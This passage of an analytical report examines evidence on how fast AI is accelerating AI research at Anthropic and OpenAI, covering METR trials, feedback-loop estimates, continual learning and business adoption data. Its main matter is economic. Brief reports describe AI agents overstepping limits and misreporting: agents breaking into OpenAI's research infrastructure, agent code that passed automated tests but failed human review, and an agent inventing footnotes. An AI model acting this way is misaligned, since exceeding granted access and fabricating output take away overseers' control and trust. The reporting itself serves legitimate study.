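Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, uses the same scale. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating. In August, about 26 percent of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1 percent in February.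 More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

So the 26 percent still includes human corrections and approvals. The rating also depends on Anthropic's own model, and a sample from July may include work that nobody would have done without AI. The share grew from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, which is probably too much for these problems to explain. However, the figure doesn't show whether the work that people still direct includes the decisions that determine how fast research moves.

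OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories and found growth in all of them between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total. People also had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI nevertheless believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

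Results on tests of research skill are just as uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but solve few of the complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. An optimisation problem gives the AI a score after every attempt, whereas a researcher whose training run has gone wrong may not know which of a hundred components to suspect, and each check may take hours.

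AI models are getting better at judging what to try next in research. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models made the better decision half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, did so 64 percent of the time.

### What researchers report

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers did tasks that were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. When METR gave similar tasks to an AI agent working alone, the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review.

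That result is now history, since it concerns the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial, and by February 2026 its data suggested that newer tools did speed developers up, as METR told its supporters. But the method had begun to break down. Some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR therefore considers its new estimate a likely lower bound. (The second trial also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have put some people off.)

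In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. Value is a better measure than speed, because a programmer who makes five times as many small tools hasn't necessarily produced five times as much value. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. Cunningham and colleagues give the survey's range as 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind. METR also examined some respondents' public work and found tentative signs that the highest estimates were too high.

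Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about fourfold in the document that accompanied Mythos Preview. Two months earlier, the company had argued in a risk report that AI was not yet close to automating its research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR found the survey nearly useless as evidence about the level of risk because of its size, its wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

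### From faster coding to faster research

Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up coding would overstate how much it speeds up research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with four weeks of coding, three of waiting for experiments and three of reading, discussing and deciding. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes six and a half weeks, which is about 1.5 times as fast. If the coding took no time, the project would still take six weeks.

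AI can shorten some of the other steps too. OpenAI's researchers now ask for less help in one of the main internal technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding sessions for colleagues with broken experiments. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a lot. The company expects that as automation advances, the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and hold back progress.

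How much faster would researchers have to work for AI progress to go twice as fast? Anthropic estimated that it would take about ten times the gain it had observed, or roughly a 40-fold speed-up. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author finds this far too pessimistic and guesses that fivefold would be enough. The same essay puts the figure at around eightfold in a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, Lifland and Kokotajlo's group. Davidson and Houlden's equations, at their middle values, require ten times as much research labour. If each relationship has the same strength at every level, these estimates also give the effect of a fourfold speed-up:

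| Estimate | Labour speed-up that doubles the pace of progress | Pace after a fourfold labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 times | 1.6 times |
| Davidson and Houlden's equations | 10 times | 1.5 times |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 1.3 times |

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's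 *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

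Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the unreleased internal models rule this out. The findings surprised some experts, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Faster progress can have causes other than automated research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI did very little research. Models that reason at length arrived at roughly the same time. METR's baseline also starts at about that time, so the new doubling is in addition to the earlier speedup.

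*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the new acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors mattered in late 2025. On these figures, progress without AI's help would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Researchers would have to work 3.4 times as fast to produce that gain by Redwood Research's conversion, and nearly five times as fast by the AI Futures Project's model. Both figures are well above the gains in METR's May survey. Newer models may have closed part of the gap since then, or the true pace may be closer to the bottom of METR's range.

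Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August it reported publicly that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. In a confidential version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and considered it more likely too high than too low, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

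This is some of the best evidence for the AI-research-first view, because progress sped up at a company where automated labour had grown enormously, and training compute can't explain the speedup. However, Anthropic's total stock of chips was also growing, so the result is little help in predicting how research would go on fixed hardware. The result also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI could improve quickly without getting much better at ordinary work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the public version.

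The simulations of a software explosion leave out deliberate delays like those at OpenAI. In July the company discovered that agents had broken into its research infrastructure, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The number of chips assigned to experiments with models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week, but researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. Restrictions on one model may therefore redirect research more than they slow it.

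### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A doubling of the pace could be a one-time gain. To estimate how strong the feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

returns to research × gain in research productivity per index point × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 comes from Epoch AI's data, in which 1 percent more training compute goes with a score 0.065 points higher on the capabilities index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that more efficient software has the same effect as more compute, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set the returns to research at 1, as in their earlier calculation from tripling efficiency and tripling research effort. The gain in research productivity per point must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8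 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

To see how far AI was from this threshold, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out together with Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If research productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, the average gain per point was:

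ln 4 / 16 = 1.39 / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9 percent

At that rate, the feedback is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. To reach 15 percent per point, the same 16 points would have had to make research almost twelve times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. The figure is self-reported and describes how much AI helps people with their work, but research also needs experiments. If labour has half the weight in research, fourfold labour productivity only doubles research productivity, and the gain per point falls to about 4 percent. The inputs to the calculation also don't quite match, because the staff were describing their work with Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

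But the threshold could be much lower. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold is 7 percent. A fourfold gain would then be enough, but a twofold gain still wouldn't be. If efficiency doubles each year, the threshold is about 24 percent. The answer depends as much on the growth rate of efficiency, which is disputed, as on what Anthropic's staff reported.

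An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. Suppose the first eight points made research 1.2 times as productive, and the next eight made it four times as productive overall. The later points would then have added about 15 percent each, which is the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point probably is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The gain could fall again if AI runs out of tasks it can easily speed up. They note that when AI systems optimise algorithms on their own, the improvements often become much smaller after the first few.

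### Disclosures that would help most

Anthropic or OpenAI could measure the gain per point directly by randomly assigning research teams to use either the newest model or an older one. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see such a trial. It would avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, because nobody would have to work without AI. If the models were only one point apart, the effect would be too small to detect. But if they were ten points apart, a gain of 15 percent per point would make the teams with the newest model 4.7 times as productive as the others, and a gain of 9 percent would make them 2.4 times as productive. The main difficulty would be measuring research output. One possibility is to track what share of the technical advances in each new model came from AI.

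Spending data would provide a second estimate. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers should match their contribution to research. Older work by Epoch AI implies that one index point is worth 15 to 30 percent more copies of the same AI. Under Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a gain of 15 percent per point would then require AI researchers to account for at least half of research spending. No company has published this share. OpenAI has revealed that a closely related share grew 100-fold, but not what it grew to.

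The companies could also publish how much compute they used to train their recent models, which would make estimates of efficiency growth more reliable. The mandatory reports that Chan and colleagues propose would follow a common standard and go to governments and independent auditors. OpenAI also favours a legal duty to publicly track progress towards self-improving AI. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have.

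METR's visit showed how useful such access can be and where its limits are. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A regulator or an auditor bound to secrecy could examine that evidence without helping competitors.

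## Learning on the job and real-world data as limits on automating ordinary work

An AI model can outscore specialists on hard tests and still do a job poorly, because it usually starts each task without the experience a colleague would have built up. After a month, a new bookkeeper knows which client always pays late and which invoices the owner insists on checking. A model may have far more accounting knowledge, but the owner may still have to give it these details again every day.

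Continual learning, or improving from experience after deployment, would close that gap. Current models do this only partly. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, but developers normally leave them fixed after release, so praise or criticism in a chat doesn't change them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude seems to remember returning users because the system stores facts from earlier chats in a separate database and looks them up.

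### Three tasks from one job

In February 2026, an Epoch AI researcher tried to hand over three parts of their job to AI agents and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt.

| Task | Result | Even odds of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for GATE, Epoch's growth model | Working site, but many predictions differed greatly from the original's | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about a forecasting survey | Readable draft with errors and unsupported claims | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
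| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text reached one site, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The researcher gave Claude about forty comments on the article over two rounds. Claude fixed some problems but introduced others, and the researcher decided it would be easier to start again. The copying is mostly tedious and takes a person about two hours, but one agent failed at it completely.

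*Cortex* (2026) offers a way to tell how many of these problems better learning would have fixed, which is to test a model with the information it needs and then without it. If the model does well only with the information, the problem is memory. If it does badly both times, it may lack the ability. Claude didn't know the researcher's preferences as a writer, which is a memory problem, and the researcher expected continual learning to help there. But the other agent invented footnotes even though the real ones were in the document it was copying, which looks like a lack of ability.

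This is one person's experience with agents that are now outdated, but it suggests that an AI employee needs more than the ability to learn on the job.

### Patel's argument

Patel (2025) thinks models' inability to learn on the job is the main limit on automating ordinary work. By June 2025 he had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast, for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and adjusting, but nothing he wrote in a prompt improved a model in the same way.

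Patel compared the situation to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, sending the student away at the first mistake, and giving written notes to the next one. No beginner could play Charlie Parker just from reading the notes, however good they became. He concluded that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

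Erdil had given Patel a similar example in their interview. Claude could probably explain how to get through Mount Moon, a cave in the video game Pokémon Red, but when it played the game it lacked the skill to do so and got stuck there for 48 hours.

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Patel that AI learning differs from human learning only in degree. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. He said AI was worse than people at judging its own work and needed more examples, but was improving in both respects. He thought a little extra training would solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet made this easy for customers to do. He added that something other than learning was holding AI back on most useful tasks. The footnotes in the Epoch test are an example of this.

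### Ways to keep experience

The simplest way to give a model experience is to leave everything in its context, the text it can read at once. This works well within a session, but the context fills up. Patel found that when he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed it to the model, the next suggestions improved. According to Transformer, several companies offer contexts of one to two million tokens, or word fragments, and two million is about 25 novels. An agent that produces 50,000 tokens of useful records a day would fill a two-million-token context in 40 days. Farhat and Desmond (2026) point out in *Decoupling Memory from Context* that each answer costs more and performance gets worse long before the context is full.

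Agents such as Claude Code therefore compress old sessions into a summary. Patel complained that Claude Code often undid an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

Retrieval keeps the records outside the context and fetches only what seems relevant. Farhat and Desmond's system links stored strategies and fetches a small connected group for each question, so the model reads the same amount however large the store grows. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests a shared memory of this kind and finds that lessons from one model also help another, which is useful to a firm that changes AI suppliers. Retrieval fails when the system misses an old lesson that applies, and it can't help with a skill that nobody can put into words.

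A developer can instead fine-tune the model, which means training it further at intervals on records of its work. A popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Google sells this as a service for its Gemini models. LoRA suits small changes better than large new skills. Every update also needs training equipment and a new round of safety tests, which *Learning on the Job* notes many organisations can't afford.

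The most ambitious method changes the weights continually while the model works. A long-standing problem with this is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model knew. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model that learned four tasks in sequence kept 31 percent of its recall of the first. On a test of general language ability, it was 37 percent worse than the original model after one update and 52 percent worse after four. This method confines all its updates to a limited space, so others may forget less. Forgetting may also be less complete than it looks. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that a model that no longer states a fact can still show a trace of it in the probabilities it assigns to different answers.

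Google researchers have tried to reduce forgetting with a design called Nested Learning, in which some weights change quickly and others slowly. Their test model has at most 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading model. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the design probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

A model that learns from its users also needs a way to identify reliable feedback. A client may approve a set of accounts without reading them, and a malicious user may teach the model something harmful. Mistakes stored in the model's weights are harder to correct than mistakes in written notes, which are easy to delete, because they are hard to find.

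### How much agents learned in 2026 tests

Some people expect notes and long contexts to be enough. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Mowshowitz thinks AI would transform the world even without continual learning.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much agents gain from experience in six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing conventions. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for some other goods, for example, and halfway through the owners reorganise the tables. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores the share it doesn't use. Asawa and colleagues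 run the same system with and without its earlier experience and calculate:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent saves 20 percent of its queries when it starts fresh and 40 percent with experience, its gain is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 percent. The best system across all six fields, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context, gained 25.4 percent. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2 percent. ACE, a purpose-built memory system, gained 8.6 percent and cost more to run than any other system. Agents often kept an early wrong belief after feedback had contradicted it.

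So the crude method beat the clever ones, which is encouraging for Lambert, but it left three quarters of the possible gain. (Nobody could capture all of it, since even a perfect learner needs some queries to find out how the database works.)

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to a job. More than fifty professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in which later work builds on earlier work. In one, an engineer's assistant lists the bug fixes missing from an old chip design, adapts and tests some of them, and writes a notice for customers who already own the chip. The weights stay fixed, but agents may keep notes and skills. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7 percent of the assignments when it could revise each one once after feedback. It finished all five in 23.3 percent of the tasks.

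These figures probably understate the quality of the work. Assignments average about 27 requirements, an agent must meet every one to pass, and one failed assignment ends the series. If an agent met 99 percent of requirements and its errors were independent, it would pass 76 percent of the assignments it attempted, complete about 48 percent of all assignments and finish 26 percent of the tasks. Real errors cluster, so the true share of requirements met is likely to be lower than 99 percent. The exam mostly shows how rarely agents complete a long series of assignments without an error, so the completion rate alone can't distinguish poor learning from carelessness.

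AI companies' predictions have been more optimistic than these results. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026. In August 2026, Patel still described it as a future development.

### Practice on simulated work

Reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they practise and much less good at others. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Mechanize's founders, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), attribute this to the quality of the practice rather than the learning method. They compare training in the environments of 2025 to becoming a software engineer with no internet access, a messaging program that can't search, and no way to work with more than two people at once.

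Erdil and colleagues propose training a model first on records of professionals at work, so that it succeeds often enough to earn some reward, and then letting it practise in much richer simulations. GPT-3 became able to learn from a few examples in its prompt because its training text was so large and varied. They expect sufficiently varied practice to similarly produce a general ability to learn from success and failure. Companies could then deploy models in real jobs and let them learn there. If this is right, continual learning needs a great deal of data but no fundamentally new algorithm.

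DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, practised on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) calculate that training with a thousand times as much compute, roughly what companies use for a leading model's initial training, would require tasks that take a person about 6,000 years. They put the order of magnitude at 10,000 years.

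The cost of writing these tasks would not be prohibitive. Ten thousand years of round-the-clock work is about 44,000 working years. If a specialist who costs $200,000 a year took as long to write each task as a person takes to do it, the whole set would cost about $9 billion, less than a fifth of what OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026. Software tasks could cost far less. Barnett and colleagues suggest having AI rebuild existing programs from a specification, since a computer can check whether the copy behaves like the original.

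Grading is the harder part. A computer can run a test on a program, but it can't easily tell whether the code will be hard to maintain in two years, or whether the program does what a customer who gave vague instructions wanted. For similar reasons, Barnett and colleagues doubt that rebuilding software will lead to full automation. Erdil and colleagues conclude that software engineering may be one of the first office jobs AI changes but one of the last it takes over completely, because a full replacement has to do almost everything a person can do at a computer.

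### What deployment would add

In real work, AI agents encounter situations that nobody thought to simulate, and customers complain when the result is wrong. An AI company could collect what its agents learn in thousands of workplaces, train the central model on it, and send out better agents, which more customers would use. The company would get this data as a by-product of work that customers already pay for, whereas in Cunningham and colleagues' model it buys data with its revenue.

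If AI can learn ordinary jobs only by doing them, a laboratory can't get the necessary experience through research alone, however many automated researchers it has. This is an argument for the broad-automation view that doesn't depend on chips.

Patel has become more cautious about how explosive the process would be. In June 2025 he suggested that a model which pooled the experience of all its copies would in effect learn every job in the world, and might quickly become superintelligent with no further progress in algorithms. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected a weak form of continual learning within a year and the human-level form only after another five to ten years, with rivals copying each advance. He also expected diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn far more than the next thousand.

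By August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel expected the leader's advantage to grow, because the best model would get the most difficult work and the most useful corrections. He noted that Anthropic had used Mythos internally for four months before releasing it. If models learned continually, that delay would have lost Anthropic four months of lessons.

Both effects could be real. Suppose a problem comes up once in a million jobs. If each agent does one job, the chance that at least one agent meets the problem is 0.1 percent with a thousand agents and 63 percent with a million. A larger fleet therefore adds little knowledge of common problems but a lot about rare ones, and knowing about rare problems matters more in medicine or aviation than in tidying transcripts.

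Customers may not want to share what their agents learn, since much of it will be about their own business. Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to those who agree and to withhold the best models from those who refuse. Cost is another obstacle to giving each customer a separate version of a model. By his rough estimate, a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its chips efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 texts at once. A large firm could keep that many agents busy on its own version, but a single user with a personal version might pay more than a hundred times as much for each answer. LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, would avoid most of this cost if those weights can hold what a company's agents have learned.

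### Whether AI researchers face the same limit

If automated AI researchers also need to learn on the job, the software loop may stall for the same reason as office automation. In his December essay, Patel called it "super implausible" that an AI that lacks a child's ability to learn would work out how to build one that has it, when people have been trying for most of a century. He also argued that it would be pointless for AI companies to pay to train models on spreadsheets and slides if they expected a general learner soon. But a company that expects to automate research in three years still needs revenue until then, and it can earn some from customers who use spreadsheets.

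One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied to Patel's June essay that this was their only serious disagreement. The writer forecast that superhuman AI programmers would arrive by about early 2028 and speed up research so much that flexible learning, which might otherwise arrive in 2032, would arrive later in 2028.

Greenblatt also expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people. An AI could make up for slow learning with far more practice, and every other copy could use what one copy learned at great expense. He sees human-level learning efficiency as a very late milestone because leading training runs were about to use thousands of times as much computation as a person's lifetime of learning. An AI that learned as efficiently as people do from that much computation would be vastly superhuman.

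*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on whether AI agents benefit from experience. It gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its files and history from problem to problem, and another started fresh every time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced copies led by 24 points on a 100-point scale. At the end they led by 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still did better with experience than without.

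For research of this kind, then, a lack of memory slows the work but hardly affects the result. The delay still matters to a company short of chips, because an agent that starts fresh repeats experiments whose answers it once knew. The study is small. Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once, and half an hour is too short to test the judgement that a human researcher builds over years of failed projects.

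METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic doubled is further evidence, because the doubling came without anything Patel would count as human-like learning on the job. The company is far from full automation, but the lack of such learning evidently didn't prevent a substantial speed-up.

AI companies can also work around the limit unusually easily. An AI company has unmatched records of its own work, as Chan and colleagues point out. It owns the model, so it can fine-tune it on those records as often as it likes without asking a supplier or a customer. It also runs enough agents to serve its own version of the weights efficiently. It has to solve the problem for only one workplace, whereas an AI meant to replace office workers generally has to solve it for millions of workplaces, most with worse records.

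Removing the limit for everyone else is a further step, and how hard it is depends on which diagnosis is right. If the missing piece is an algorithm, automated researchers could look for it, using tests like Asawa and colleagues' to score each attempt. If Mechanize's founders are right and the missing piece is rich practice, automated researchers can help build it. Mechanize has already partly automated the creation of its own training tasks, and its engineers spend most of their time prompting coding agents. Building practice this way should work best for software and worst for jobs in which success depends on how people react. A simulated client will pay late only in ways its designer thought of, so a company that wants to know whether its AI bookkeeper has learned to handle real clients will have to wait until their invoices fall due.

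## Business adoption and output data, and which work is being automated first

In their 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett also forecast that AI would "first automate a large share of the general workforce", in many industries at once, and only later become able to do all of research and development. They expected several waves of automation to displace workers on a large scale and change public opinion before AI brought explosive growth or rapid medical progress. Science and technology would accelerate greatly only once AI had mastered the messy demands of real-world work.

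They rejected the idea that AI would automate science first and everything else afterwards. Chan and colleagues defend a narrower version of that idea, about AI research rather than science in general. They expect AI companies to automate AI research early because it is digital, easy to check and valuable to the companies.

Both forecasts are about full automation. Neither research nor any large part of the workforce is fully automated, so the evidence so far is about partial automation.

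### How much businesses use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and early May. By late 2026 it was 25.0 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Six months earlier, only 22.7 percent had expected to be using AI by then, so businesses have adopted it slightly faster than they planned. Older figures aren't comparable because until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, whereas it now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

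The Census figure counts every business equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. Most of this use was limited. Among the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66 percent used it only to help people with their tasks. AI had reduced employment in 2 percent of firms.

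*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia at about the same time, and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. Because the surveys differ so much, adoption rates are a poor measure of automation, and the executives' answers about effects are more useful. More than 90 percent reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89 percent reported no effect on sales per employee. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

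Central banks helped run most of these surveys, and in the United States their staff verified who was answering, a check that paid online polls often lack. But the last answers date from January 2026, so they miss most of this year's progress in agents. The surveys also leave out firms that don't exist yet, which may use AI the most.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June, found a similar pattern. Eighty percent of those who used AI in their jobs said it had made them more productive, but only 37 percent of respondents attributed any of their company's operating profit to it, about the same share as a year earlier. Fourteen percent said AI had helped shrink their company's workforce, although 32 percent had expected this the year before. The sample is far from typical, because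 more than a third of respondents work for organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. The effects on profit are also the respondents' own estimates.

Surveys of workers show that many people use AI for a small part of their time. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year as of August, but only 16 percent used it daily, compared with 44 percent in the technology industry. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling, which makes its figures more representative than McKinsey's. However, the figures don't distinguish daily users who ask a chatbot one question a day from those who hand most of their job to an agent.

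Hours are a better measure. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports national survey estimates that workers used generative AI in 6.3 percent of their work hours in May and saved time equal to 2.2 percent of their total hours. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 adults, found that the 9 percent of workers who save at least eight hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved. Both surveys rely on self-reports, which METR's first trial with programmers showed can be badly wrong, and saved hours don't always lead to extra output.

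### Layoffs and young workers

The waves of displacement that Erdil and Barnett predicted haven't arrived. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Lichtenberg reports. That is about 0.13 percent of the roughly 160 million US jobs. The count misses hiring freezes and jobs that aren't refilled, and some companies may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A separate monthly count of announced job cuts attributed to AI peaked at 38,579 in May and fell to 1,265 in October. Goldman also estimates that construction work linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the normal trend since 2022.

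The clearest sign of trouble is among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees at a fixed group of firms. They divided occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI could affect. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks.

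Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in their sample, which includes few very small firms, than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

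French data show a similar change in hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist the work. But fewer contracts have ended too, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Even if AI caused all of these changes, they would amount to slower hiring in one age group, not displacement across the workforce.

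### Slow adoption or lack of ability

Small effects on jobs could mean that AI can't do the work or that companies have been slow to adopt it. Coding agents help distinguish the two explanations, because any company can buy tools close to those the AI laboratories use. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code by the spring of 2026, yet only about two in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had moved beyond trials of coding agents. Cost explains some of the delay, since one in five said that operating expenses limited their organisation's use of AI.

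Companies may also postpone job cuts that AI already makes possible. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that firms have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns, according to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). Goldman expects hiring and firing to stay low for another year, Lichtenberg reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. A recession could therefore bring a wave of automation layoffs without any new advance in AI.

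Slow adoption is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it were, the French firms that use AI most should already need fewer workers, unless higher productivity also brought them more customers. AI agents still fail at long series of ordinary tasks, partly because they learn little on the job. However, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms that use AI in more business functions, and invest more in it, are more likely to report job cuts. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that deeper adoption would displace more workers even with today's systems.

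The difference matters for the forecasts because Erdil and Barnett argue mainly from ability. In their view, an AI that could do everything a researcher does could already do most other jobs. Even if that is true, research could still be automated first, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, while a hospital or an insurer may need years to reorganise. Suppose a model released in 2030 could do both kinds of work. If AI companies took six months to automate their research and other employers took five years to automate their jobs, the AI companies would finish before most people had seen widespread displacement of workers.

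### Research results in mathematics and computer science

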